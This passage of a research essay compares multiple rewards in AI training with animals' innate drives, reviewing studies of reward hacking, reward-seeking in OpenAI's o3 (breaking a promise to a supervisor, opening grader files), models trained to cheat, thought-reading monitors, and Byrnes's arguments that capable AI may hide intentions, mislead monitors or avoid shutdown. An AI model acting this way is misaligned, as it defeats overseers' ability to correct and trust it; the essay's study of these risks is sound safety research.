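| Average of the weights trained with no detectors and with the veto | 66.0% | 62.6% |

This experiment is the closest thing to a direct test of whether more reward terms reduce cheating. Adding a term for passing the detectors made the generator worse than using no detectors at all. Ban and colleagues argue that the term becomes one more target, and the generator can earn credit for it without making a good picture. The veto gives no credit for passing, but it did not raise the overall win rate either. With the veto, the generator won more often on clean writing and following the request, and less often on composition.

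Ban and colleagues ran each kind of training only once. They chose the best of five stages of training using the same 1,000 prompts on which they report results, so the percentages are probably a little high. They also measured overall picture quality, not how often the generator cheated. In blind votes by users, the version with averaged weights gained 69 points over the original on the rating scale of Arena, the company that ran the study.

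The veto resembles the hormone that stops the sea slug from eating while it lays its eggs. Liu and colleagues' length reward, which a wrong answer can't earn, works similarly. In both cases the engineers did better by letting one reward switch off another than by weighing the two on a common scale. The veto's weakness is that a detector can look only for faults that somebody has already noticed and described.

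### Several learned aims or one

Training a language model on several rewards does not necessarily give it several aims. A model trained on correctness, format and length may learn three separate habits, or it may learn one general aim of working out what the grader will reward and doing that. The two models behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the engineers intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell them apart. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To change those beliefs, they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles, memos and transcripts. In the documents for one copy, graders reward one style of programming and users prefer another. For the other copy,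 the styles are swapped. The styles are equally good, such as building a list in one compact line or in an explicit loop. The measure is

grader gap = (how often the model uses a style when the grader rewards it and users don't want it) − (how often it uses that style when users want it and the grader rewards the other).

If a model builds lists in one line 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 points. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap. Using a prompt to tell the model what the grader wants would not work as well, because models often recognise such prompts as tests. To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the company's leaders. On short programming tasks, each model sided with the party it had learned to please.

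They then applied the method to stages of one training run of o3, an OpenAI model, before any safety training. Over 14 programming tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its preferences between users, leaders and an invented European law changed little. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that late in training the model broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. Early in training the figures were 40% and 24%.

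The late model had broken the promise about as often before reading the invented documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. During training, its honesty came to depend on its beliefs about the grader. The strength of the trend varied between tests, and nearly all the tests involved programming, where models get the most reinforcement and can often see what the tests check.

Earlier evidence suggested the same thing. A late version of o3 was asked for an odd number but answered 4 when a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when nothing in the prompt or the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

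A reward-seeking model is like the ideal rat, who wants only descendants, because reward decides which behaviour spreads in training, as fitness does in evolution. A rat cannot sense her fitness, but a language model has more information about its reward. It has read a great deal about how companies train models, and the tests that will score its program may be in the folder where it is working. Højmark and colleagues found that the versions of o3 they studied searched for the grader's files or opened them in up to a third of samples from some tests. Animals' ignorance of their fitness explains many of their drives, but this explanation is much weaker for a model that can find out what the grader rewards.

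### Why varied training may favour one aim

A habit can spread in training without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to this process. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average = (covariance of the trait with reproductive success) / (average reproductive success).

Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader, and 60% of those pass, compared with 40% of the rest. Training makes each passing answer twice as likely relative to a failing one, so the "success" of a passing answer is 2 and that of a failing answer is 1. The average success is 1.5, and its covariance with mentioning the grader is 0.05. The share of answers that mention the grader therefore rises by 0.05 / 1.5, from 50% to about 53%, though nobody rewarded the mention. In the paper's small simulated learner,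 where everything could be calculated exactly, traits that correlated with quality became more common and traits that correlated negatively with it became rarer, as the equation predicted. The harmful weights in Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey may have spread in the same way.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when reasoning about reward will win out over habits that earn reward without it. The model suggests that this depends on how varied the training tasks are. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, a model starts out 100 times as likely to use a habit that suits one kind of task as to reason about the grader. Both work equally well, and each round of training raises the odds of whatever worked by 5%. After 120 rounds on one kind of task, the habit is still 100 times as likely as the reasoning. If the 120 rounds are spread over ten kinds of task, each needs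 its own habit and gets only 12 rounds, so each habit becomes 1.8 times as likely as before. Reasoning about the grader works in all ten, so it gets all 120 rounds and becomes about 350 times as likely as before. It ends up roughly twice as likely as any of the habits.

The example assumes that what the model learns about graders on one task carries over completely to the others. If it carries over only slightly, training again favors the special habits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to test the arguments about how traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

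Training on several rewards for one kind of task differs from training on many kinds of task. A model can satisfy three fixed checks on every database query with three habits, so it hardly needs to reason about the grader. Training with five to 13 instructions per prompt is more like training on many kinds of task, because the checks change from one prompt to the next and no fixed set of habits can pass them all. Zhai and colleagues' models learned something general, since they improved on kinds of instruction that were not in their training. They could have learned to aim at doing what the user asks or at passing the checks. The tests can't separate these two aims, because the checks and the user's instructions were the same.

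How engineers should respond to cheating depends on what the model has learned. If it has learned one bad habit, such as skipping difficult tests, they can penalise the habit and expect it to fade. If it has learned to do whatever the grader rewards, a penalty may teach it only that this grader penalises skipped tests, and it will keep looking for other ways to score. Engineers often correct a wrong aim by adding training examples in which that aim leads to poor results. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this would remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will do well on the new examples too.

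This fits the results for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, had trained to cheat on programming tests. Its average grader gap for the list-building styles was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, so learning to cheat doesn't always give a model a general aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward on the current task is only one of several similar aims that training might produce, and that these aims carry different risks.

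None of these studies varied the number of reward terms and measured reward-seeking. An experiment could train copies of one model on the same tasks for the same time, giving some a single overall score, some three separate checks and some ten, and then compare their grader gaps. Another set of copies would have three checks but ten times as many kinds of task, to separate the effect of more rewards from that of more variety. The experimenters would also need to leave some ways of cheating that no checker detects, and count how often each copy used them.

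## Proposals to give AI several innate drives

Some researchers think engineers should study how innate signals teach a human brain to be curious, cautious and kind, and then build similar signals into AI. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has the most developed proposal. Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many highly specific training signals, explains Byrnes's ideas to a wider audience in an essay in Asterisk.

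### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, over 90% of a human brain by volume, includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. It produces little useful output at first and learns almost everything it does. The smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, changes little during life and sends the larger part the signals that make some things good and others bad. Byrnes argues that the larger part works in much the same way in squirrels and humans. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social skills because the smaller part rewards different things in each species.

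The steering part can also act on its own, as when a dark shape growing overhead makes a mouse run. To do this, it needs its own way to process sensory input. A mouse's cortex may learn to recognise hawks, but the neurons that do so differ from mouse to mouse, so genes can't connect them to the escape response in advance. The superior colliculus, a separate and mostly innate visual area, detects the shape instead.

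Innate feelings about things that genes could not specify in advance are harder to explain. Marblestone's example is the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires, since nothing in the brainstem represents scientists. To explain such feelings, Byrnes proposes a set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each takes input from many neurons in the learning part of the brain and learns to predict one signal from the steering part, such as the one for goosebumps. It keeps its connections to inputs that improve the prediction, and its other connections weaken.

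Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, uses the example of a spider to explain why learned predictors would be useful. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for one that has just crawled behind the sofa. If only the detector triggered a penalty, people could feel better by closing their eyes, and they would gradually learn that hidden spiders are fine. A predictor that has learned from visible spiders also responds to the thought of a hidden one, so the penalty continues.

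Marblestone lists some evidence that fits this picture. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect most of the species-specific detail. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which connect to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches an older bird's song, but not when the bird sings to a mate. None of these studies tested the predictors directly, and Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

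### One reward and many other signals

Byrnes thinks that the steering part of the brain sends one combined reward signal along with many narrower signals, perhaps hundreds or thousands. Someone choosing between the couch and the gym has to weigh tiredness, hunger and company, but can do only one of the two. Byrnes says he knows of no sensible way to settle this except a single reward signal. One predictor estimates how rewarding a thought is overall, and others estimate whether it will lead to, say, crying or running away.

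In Byrnes's model, the brain therefore has a single reward function with many terms. Its narrower predictors are a kind of value function. The steering part uses their output to work out the reward, whereas Dulberg and colleagues' subagents add up their values to choose an action.

A single reward can combine several drives without one taking over. Byrnes suggests a reward such as log(eating) + log(social status). Suppose an animal has ten hours, and an hour brings either 3 units of food or 2 units of company. If the reward were the plain sum of the two, the animal would spend all ten hours on food. With logarithms, each further unit adds less than the one before, so the animal divides its time. The reward for *x* hours of feeding is log(3*x*) + log(2(10 − *x*)), which is highest at *x* = 5.

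Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, takes the opposite view. He borrows the term "vicarious selectors" from the psychologist Donald Campbell for mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. Evolution has kept adding selectors that make up for one another's mistakes, and Heylighen holds that organisms never combine them into one measure of utility. He compares conscious reflection in humans to a discussion among the selectors.

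Both writers use bacteria as an example. Heylighen describes a bacterium that changes direction when food becomes scarcer or poison more concentrated. Byrnes suspects that a bacterium combines food, poison and temperature into one measure of how well it is doing, and turns when that measure falls, though he calls this speculation. Where food and poison increase together, Heylighen's bacterium would turn away, while Byrnes's would carry on if the food outweighed the poison.

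Heylighen offers no experiments against a common scale, and the experiments in which rats traded sugar against brain stimulation are evidence against his view. His view is more plausible for selectors that never compete to control the same muscles, such as the immune cells and hormones he includes.

### Which drives an AI would get

Byrnes sorts possible drives by whether an intelligent machine needs them. He thinks it needs innate curiosity, at least early in training. Later it could do without this drive, because it would have learned that finding things out helps it reach its other goals. The boxes experiment supports the claim that curiosity matters early, since the reward for opening boxes was especially useful before there was any food to find. Byrnes thinks the machine may also need an innate interest in people, language or technology. Without one, a curious machine might spend its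 time finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds.

Love, guilt, a sense of fairness and fear of spiders belong in another group. Byrnes notes that some sociopaths seem to lack several social instincts and are still highly capable, so intelligence can't depend on those instincts. Engineers could also invent drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Byrnes expects developers to include curiosity, because their systems would fail without it, and to add drives they invent. He expects them to leave out the social instincts unless someone works out how they work and persuades developers to use them.

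He therefore calls for a research field devoted to designing reward functions. He complains that a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook may have a few paragraphs on what to reward, with the rest on how to maximise reward. He thinks neuroscientists interested in AI have a similar blind spot, since they study how the cortex learns and mostly ignore the hypothalamus.

Byrnes thinks that what a reward depends on matters more than how many terms it has. Most engineered rewards depend only on visible behaviour. A penalty for stealing therefore applies only when the theft is detected, and Byrnes argues that a capable learner will come to avoid getting caught rather than stealing. Adding more penalties of the same kind would not fix this. He thinks human social rewards also depend on what a person is thinking. For example, someone who is alone can feel immediate pride by imagining a friend watching.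 To copy this, engineers would have to read some of an AI's thoughts and base part of its reward on them. The AI might then learn to think in ways that mislead whatever is reading its thoughts, much as Ban and colleagues' image generator learned to pass the fault detectors without making better pictures.

### The case for a single reward

Silver, Singh and colleagues argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that a single reward is sufficient for intelligence. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger must recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead thieves. The program AlphaZero learned to play Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game, and it discovered new opening moves.

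Silver and colleagues' claim is about abilities, so it doesn't conflict with Byrnes's main worry. They expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities, which implies that a capable agent need not be kind. They also allow a single reward to be a weighted combination of several objectives.

"Reward is enough" lists reproductive success among the rewards a squirrel could maximise. But births are rare, and the paper also states that learning from a long stream of experience is impossible without feedback along the way. AlphaZero could manage with one reward per game because it could play an enormous number of games, whereas a squirrel has only one life in which to learn.

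In a reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object that weighted sums rule out some good compromises. Suppose that at the junction where left brings 10 units of food and right brings 10 of water, going straight ahead brings 4 of each. If the two weights are 0.5 each, left and right are worth 5 and straight ahead is worth 4. With any other weights that add up to 1, one side is worth more than 5 and straight ahead is still worth 4. No weighted sum therefore favours going straight ahead, though an animal that needs both food and water will survive only by going that way. The problem comes from adding, and a single number can still favour the compromise. If the reward is food multiplied by water, straight ahead scores 16 and each side scores 0.

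Hamidi and Deacon (2025) accept in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that having several drives does not rule out a single reward, because a fixed formula can merge them. They think the difficulty is that some drives act as limits. Suppose a rat gets 10 units of food a day by foraging, with a 4% risk of death, and 2 units by staying home, with no risk. If her average risk must not exceed 2%, she should forage half the time, for 6 units a day. If she instead has a single reward, food minus λ for each percentage point of risk, she will always forage when λ is below 2 and never when it is above 2. At exactly 2 she has no preference, so no value of λ makes foraging half the time better than every other choice.

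Whether animals have such limits on risk is an empirical question. A rat with no such limit might also go out every other day because she gets hungrier each day she stays home, and a single reward that depends on her hunger could produce that pattern.

### Rewards that adapt to the user

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose combining many signals into the reward for future AI agents that learn mainly by acting in the world. They want to base rewards on measured results instead of an expert's opinion of the agent's plan. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network would combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken into one number for the agent to learn from. For a user learning Spanish, the reward could be exam results. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would use these reports to adjust how it chose and combined the signals.

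This arrangement has the same two levels as Singh and colleagues' search for the best reward function, with user satisfaction in place of fitness and the measured signals in place of drives. Silver and Sutton hope a little human feedback will be enough to direct a great deal of learning.

Byrnes replies in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) by going through the signals one by one. A capable agent could force the user to exercise, drug the user to increase their sleep, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker. An agent with five years to raise a Spanish exam score could gather money to bribe the examiner. If user feedback is part of the reward, the agent could force users to give good feedback.

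Byrnes thinks that choosing carefully among combinations of signals doesn't help if every combination is dangerous. He compares a space of 100 adjustable weights to a "100-dimensional snake pit". His examples show that each signal has a loophole, but not that every mixture does. For instance, an agent that drugged its user would lose credit for steps. His argument holds only if an agent can satisfy all the measures at once without doing what the user wanted, and he expects future agents to be that capable.

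He also explains why he doesn't expect such agents to be kind by default. Most people have innate social drives, and language models pick up much of their behaviour from human writing. An agent that learned mainly from measured rewards would have neither source of kindness.

### What happens to the goals a designer leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem that bears on whether several rewards protect against over-optimising one proxy. In its model, a designer values several things, and limited resources mean that more of one eventually requires less of another. A robot's reward increases with some of these things and ignores at least one. The theorem assumes that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad for the designer, which is typically the case when each further unit of a good thing is worth less than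 the last. It also assumes that at least one of the ignored things can fall very low. Under these conditions, any such fixed reward will eventually make the designer worse off than at the start, and the loss has no limit.

Their example is a video site whose owner values advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and the well-being of the community. The table uses simpler numbers than theirs. The site has 16 units of resources to divide among the four, and the owner's utility is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the four amounts, so halving any one of them lowers utility by one point. The robot's reward counts only advertising revenue and engagement quality.

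| Revenue and quality (each) | Variety and well-being (each) | Robot's reward | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2.00 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 8.0 |
| 7 | 1 | 5.61 | 5.6 |
| 7.9 | 0.1 | 5.96 | −0.7 |
| 7.99 | 0.01 | 6.00 | −7.3 |

At first the robot helps the owner. Later it sacrifices a great deal of what the owner values for tiny gains in its reward.

More reward terms reduce the damage but don't remove it. When each ignored thing has fallen to 0.1, the owner's utility is −6.0 with one reward term, −0.7 with two and 3.9 with three. Even with three terms, the fourth thing keeps falling, and utility falls with it. The theorem holds for any number of terms short of the full list.

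Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies, which work best together. One is to make the robot leave everything outside its reward unchanged, which is hard when nobody has a full list of those things. The other is to change the reward as the world changes, so that it always covers what the owner currently cares about most. In the example, the owner could first reward revenue and variety while quality and well-being stay fixed, and the robot would bring the first two to 4. Rewarding quality and well-being next would bring those to 4 as well, which is the best possible division. An animal's bodily needs change its reward in a similar way, since food becomes more rewarding as the shortage grows, but this works only for the needs its reward function includes.

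Drives can also be satisfied. A rat stops wanting food when she is full, whereas the theorem assumes that the robot always gets more reward for more revenue. If the rewards for revenue and quality stopped growing at set points of 4 units each, the robot would have no reason to take anything more from variety or well-being. This protection comes from the set points, not from the number of drives. It is incomplete, because a capable agent might go to great lengths to make sure it never dropped below a set point.

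Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider agents with a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes, not on how the agents bring them about. An untrained robot that moves at random will probably fall over and do no harm, but a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world to increase that reward. The paper gives conditions under which a very capable agent is safe only if its reward contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants.

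By this measure, ten reward terms are hardly better than one. Ten 32-bit weights hold 320 bits, plus the bits needed to specify the ten signals. A vote between two pictures holds at most one bit, so Ban and colleagues' five million votes came to less than a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues conclude that designers who use such a reward must limit the agent's capabilities. The right limit would even be useful, just as a robot too weak to get past the second row of the table would leave the site's owner better off.

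Heylighen agrees that nobody can write down a complete utility function, but he thinks language models absorb human values, along with facts, from the enormous amount of human writing they learn to predict. These values could supply much of what a short list of rewards leaves out, provided that later training on rewards doesn't override them. He thinks animals' many selectors do protect them, because natural selection has removed lineages whose selectors kept making the same mistake. Vamplew and colleagues also think that a powerful AI would be much more likely to cause harm if it maximised one number than if it kept its objectives separate.

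### Human kindness and human contraception

Byrnes treats human social instincts as evidence that a suitable reward function can exist. Most people care about others for their own sake, which he traces to innate rewards. If a brain can be clever and kind, perhaps a machine with similar rewards could be too. He adds that nobody yet knows how the human rewards work, and that they only sometimes produce kindness.

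Contraception shows that learners don't adopt the goal that shaped their rewards, in this case reproduction. It doesn't show them departing from the rewards themselves, since couples who use it still seek the pleasure of sex. The example should therefore worry an engineer who wants a learner to be kind but rewards something that merely goes along with kindness. If the engineer managed to reward kindness itself, the question would be whether the learner would come to want what it was rewarded for.

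Byrnes gives an example in which learners avoid a reward. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would be very rewarding, but their value function, which guides their plans, already makes the prospect unattractive. Some people with an addiction even take medicines that block the drug's pleasure or make alcohol unpleasant. This is admirable in a person, but an AI that altered its own rewards in the same way would be hard for its designers to control.

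Another of Byrnes's examples weakens the argument from kindness. To show what people could expect from powerful AI without social drives, he cites the Europeans who killed or enslaved Native Americans and took their land and goods. But those Europeans presumably had the usual human social drives. Evidently such drives can fail to prevent this treatment when one group is much stronger than another, as a superintelligent machine would be much stronger than people.

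Heylighen opposes copying human drives into AI. He argues that animals compete for resources and dominance because selection rewarded survival, and that AI systems have no such history. Because users choose AI systems for their usefulness, he worries more about flattery that reinforces people's delusions than about AI seeking power. On his account, giving an AI the full set of human drives would introduce the danger of power-seeking.

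Marblestone is more hopeful. He cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has suggested that maternal instinct is encouraging because it lets a baby control a much more capable adult. Marblestone thinks Byrnes's framework could turn this idea into a research programme, and he proposes comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. Bendesky and colleagues' work on nest building in deer mice is a step in that direction. But he warns that even a perfect understanding of how brains steer themselves might not apply to a superintelligence.

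### What a designer can do that evolution could not

Evolution could not correct an animal's rewards during its life, whereas a designer can watch an AI learn, stop it and change its rewards. A designer can also give an AI knowledge that animals lack and that their drives make up for, and can train many copies at once, so rare rewards are less of an obstacle. Several of the reasons animals need many drives therefore do not apply to AI.

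On the other hand, designers have to specify what they want. Natural selection worked without a definition of fitness, because animals with unhelpful rewards left fewer descendants. Evolution also proceeded through countless failures, which a designer can't risk if the AI might cause a catastrophe.

Silver and Sutton expect user feedback to correct mistakes. In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver describes an AI that makes so many paperclips that people become distressed. He says that an AI built to support human well-being would notice the distress and change what it was optimising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model supports regular correction, but only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't stop them from changing its reward.

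Byrnes accepts that programmers can correct today's AIs when a reward leads to unwanted behavior. When a program in a boat-racing game collected points by circling while on fire, its programmers could change the reward or remove the objects that gave points. He expects such fixes to work until an AI can plan around them. Just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed brings lunch, a capable AI that expects its programmers to interfere will prepare for it, perhaps by hiding its intentions. Any early warning signs would only prompt developers to fix the visible problem and carry on.

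Heylighen replies to arguments of this kind that an AI has no urge to keep itself running and would do nothing if its electricity failed. Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on such an urge, since an AI with a five-year goal has a reason to avoid being switched off before the five years are up. Heylighen also argues that the real world has too many interacting variables for any machine to calculate how best to maximise a utility function. Even so, an AI could cause a lot of trouble with plans that are good but not perfect.

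A designer could also reward only short-term results. Byrnes agrees that an agent rewarded for the next hour's fitness would have little reason to seek power. But it would lose the ability to make long plans, which is a large part of the appeal of Silver and Sutton's agents.

Researchers disagree about how far these ideas apply to language models. Marblestone writes that if large language models can become generally intelligent without a brain-like design, we can learn little about AI safety from Byrnes's theory. In 2025 Byrnes expected that they could not. But he thinks his argument about visible behaviour applies to any language model that gets its abilities mostly from reinforcement learning.

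Another of his arguments applies less well to language models. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes predicts that loopholes in rewards will again become a serious problem because engineers write reward functions in code, not in ordinary language. But a language model used as a grader can follow written instructions about what to reward. Byrnes replies that a learned grader changes the form of the loopholes but doesn't close them. He thinks some reward function would probably produce an AI that is both highly capable and compassionate, but he urges researchers to stay open to the possibility that they couldn't build such a function.
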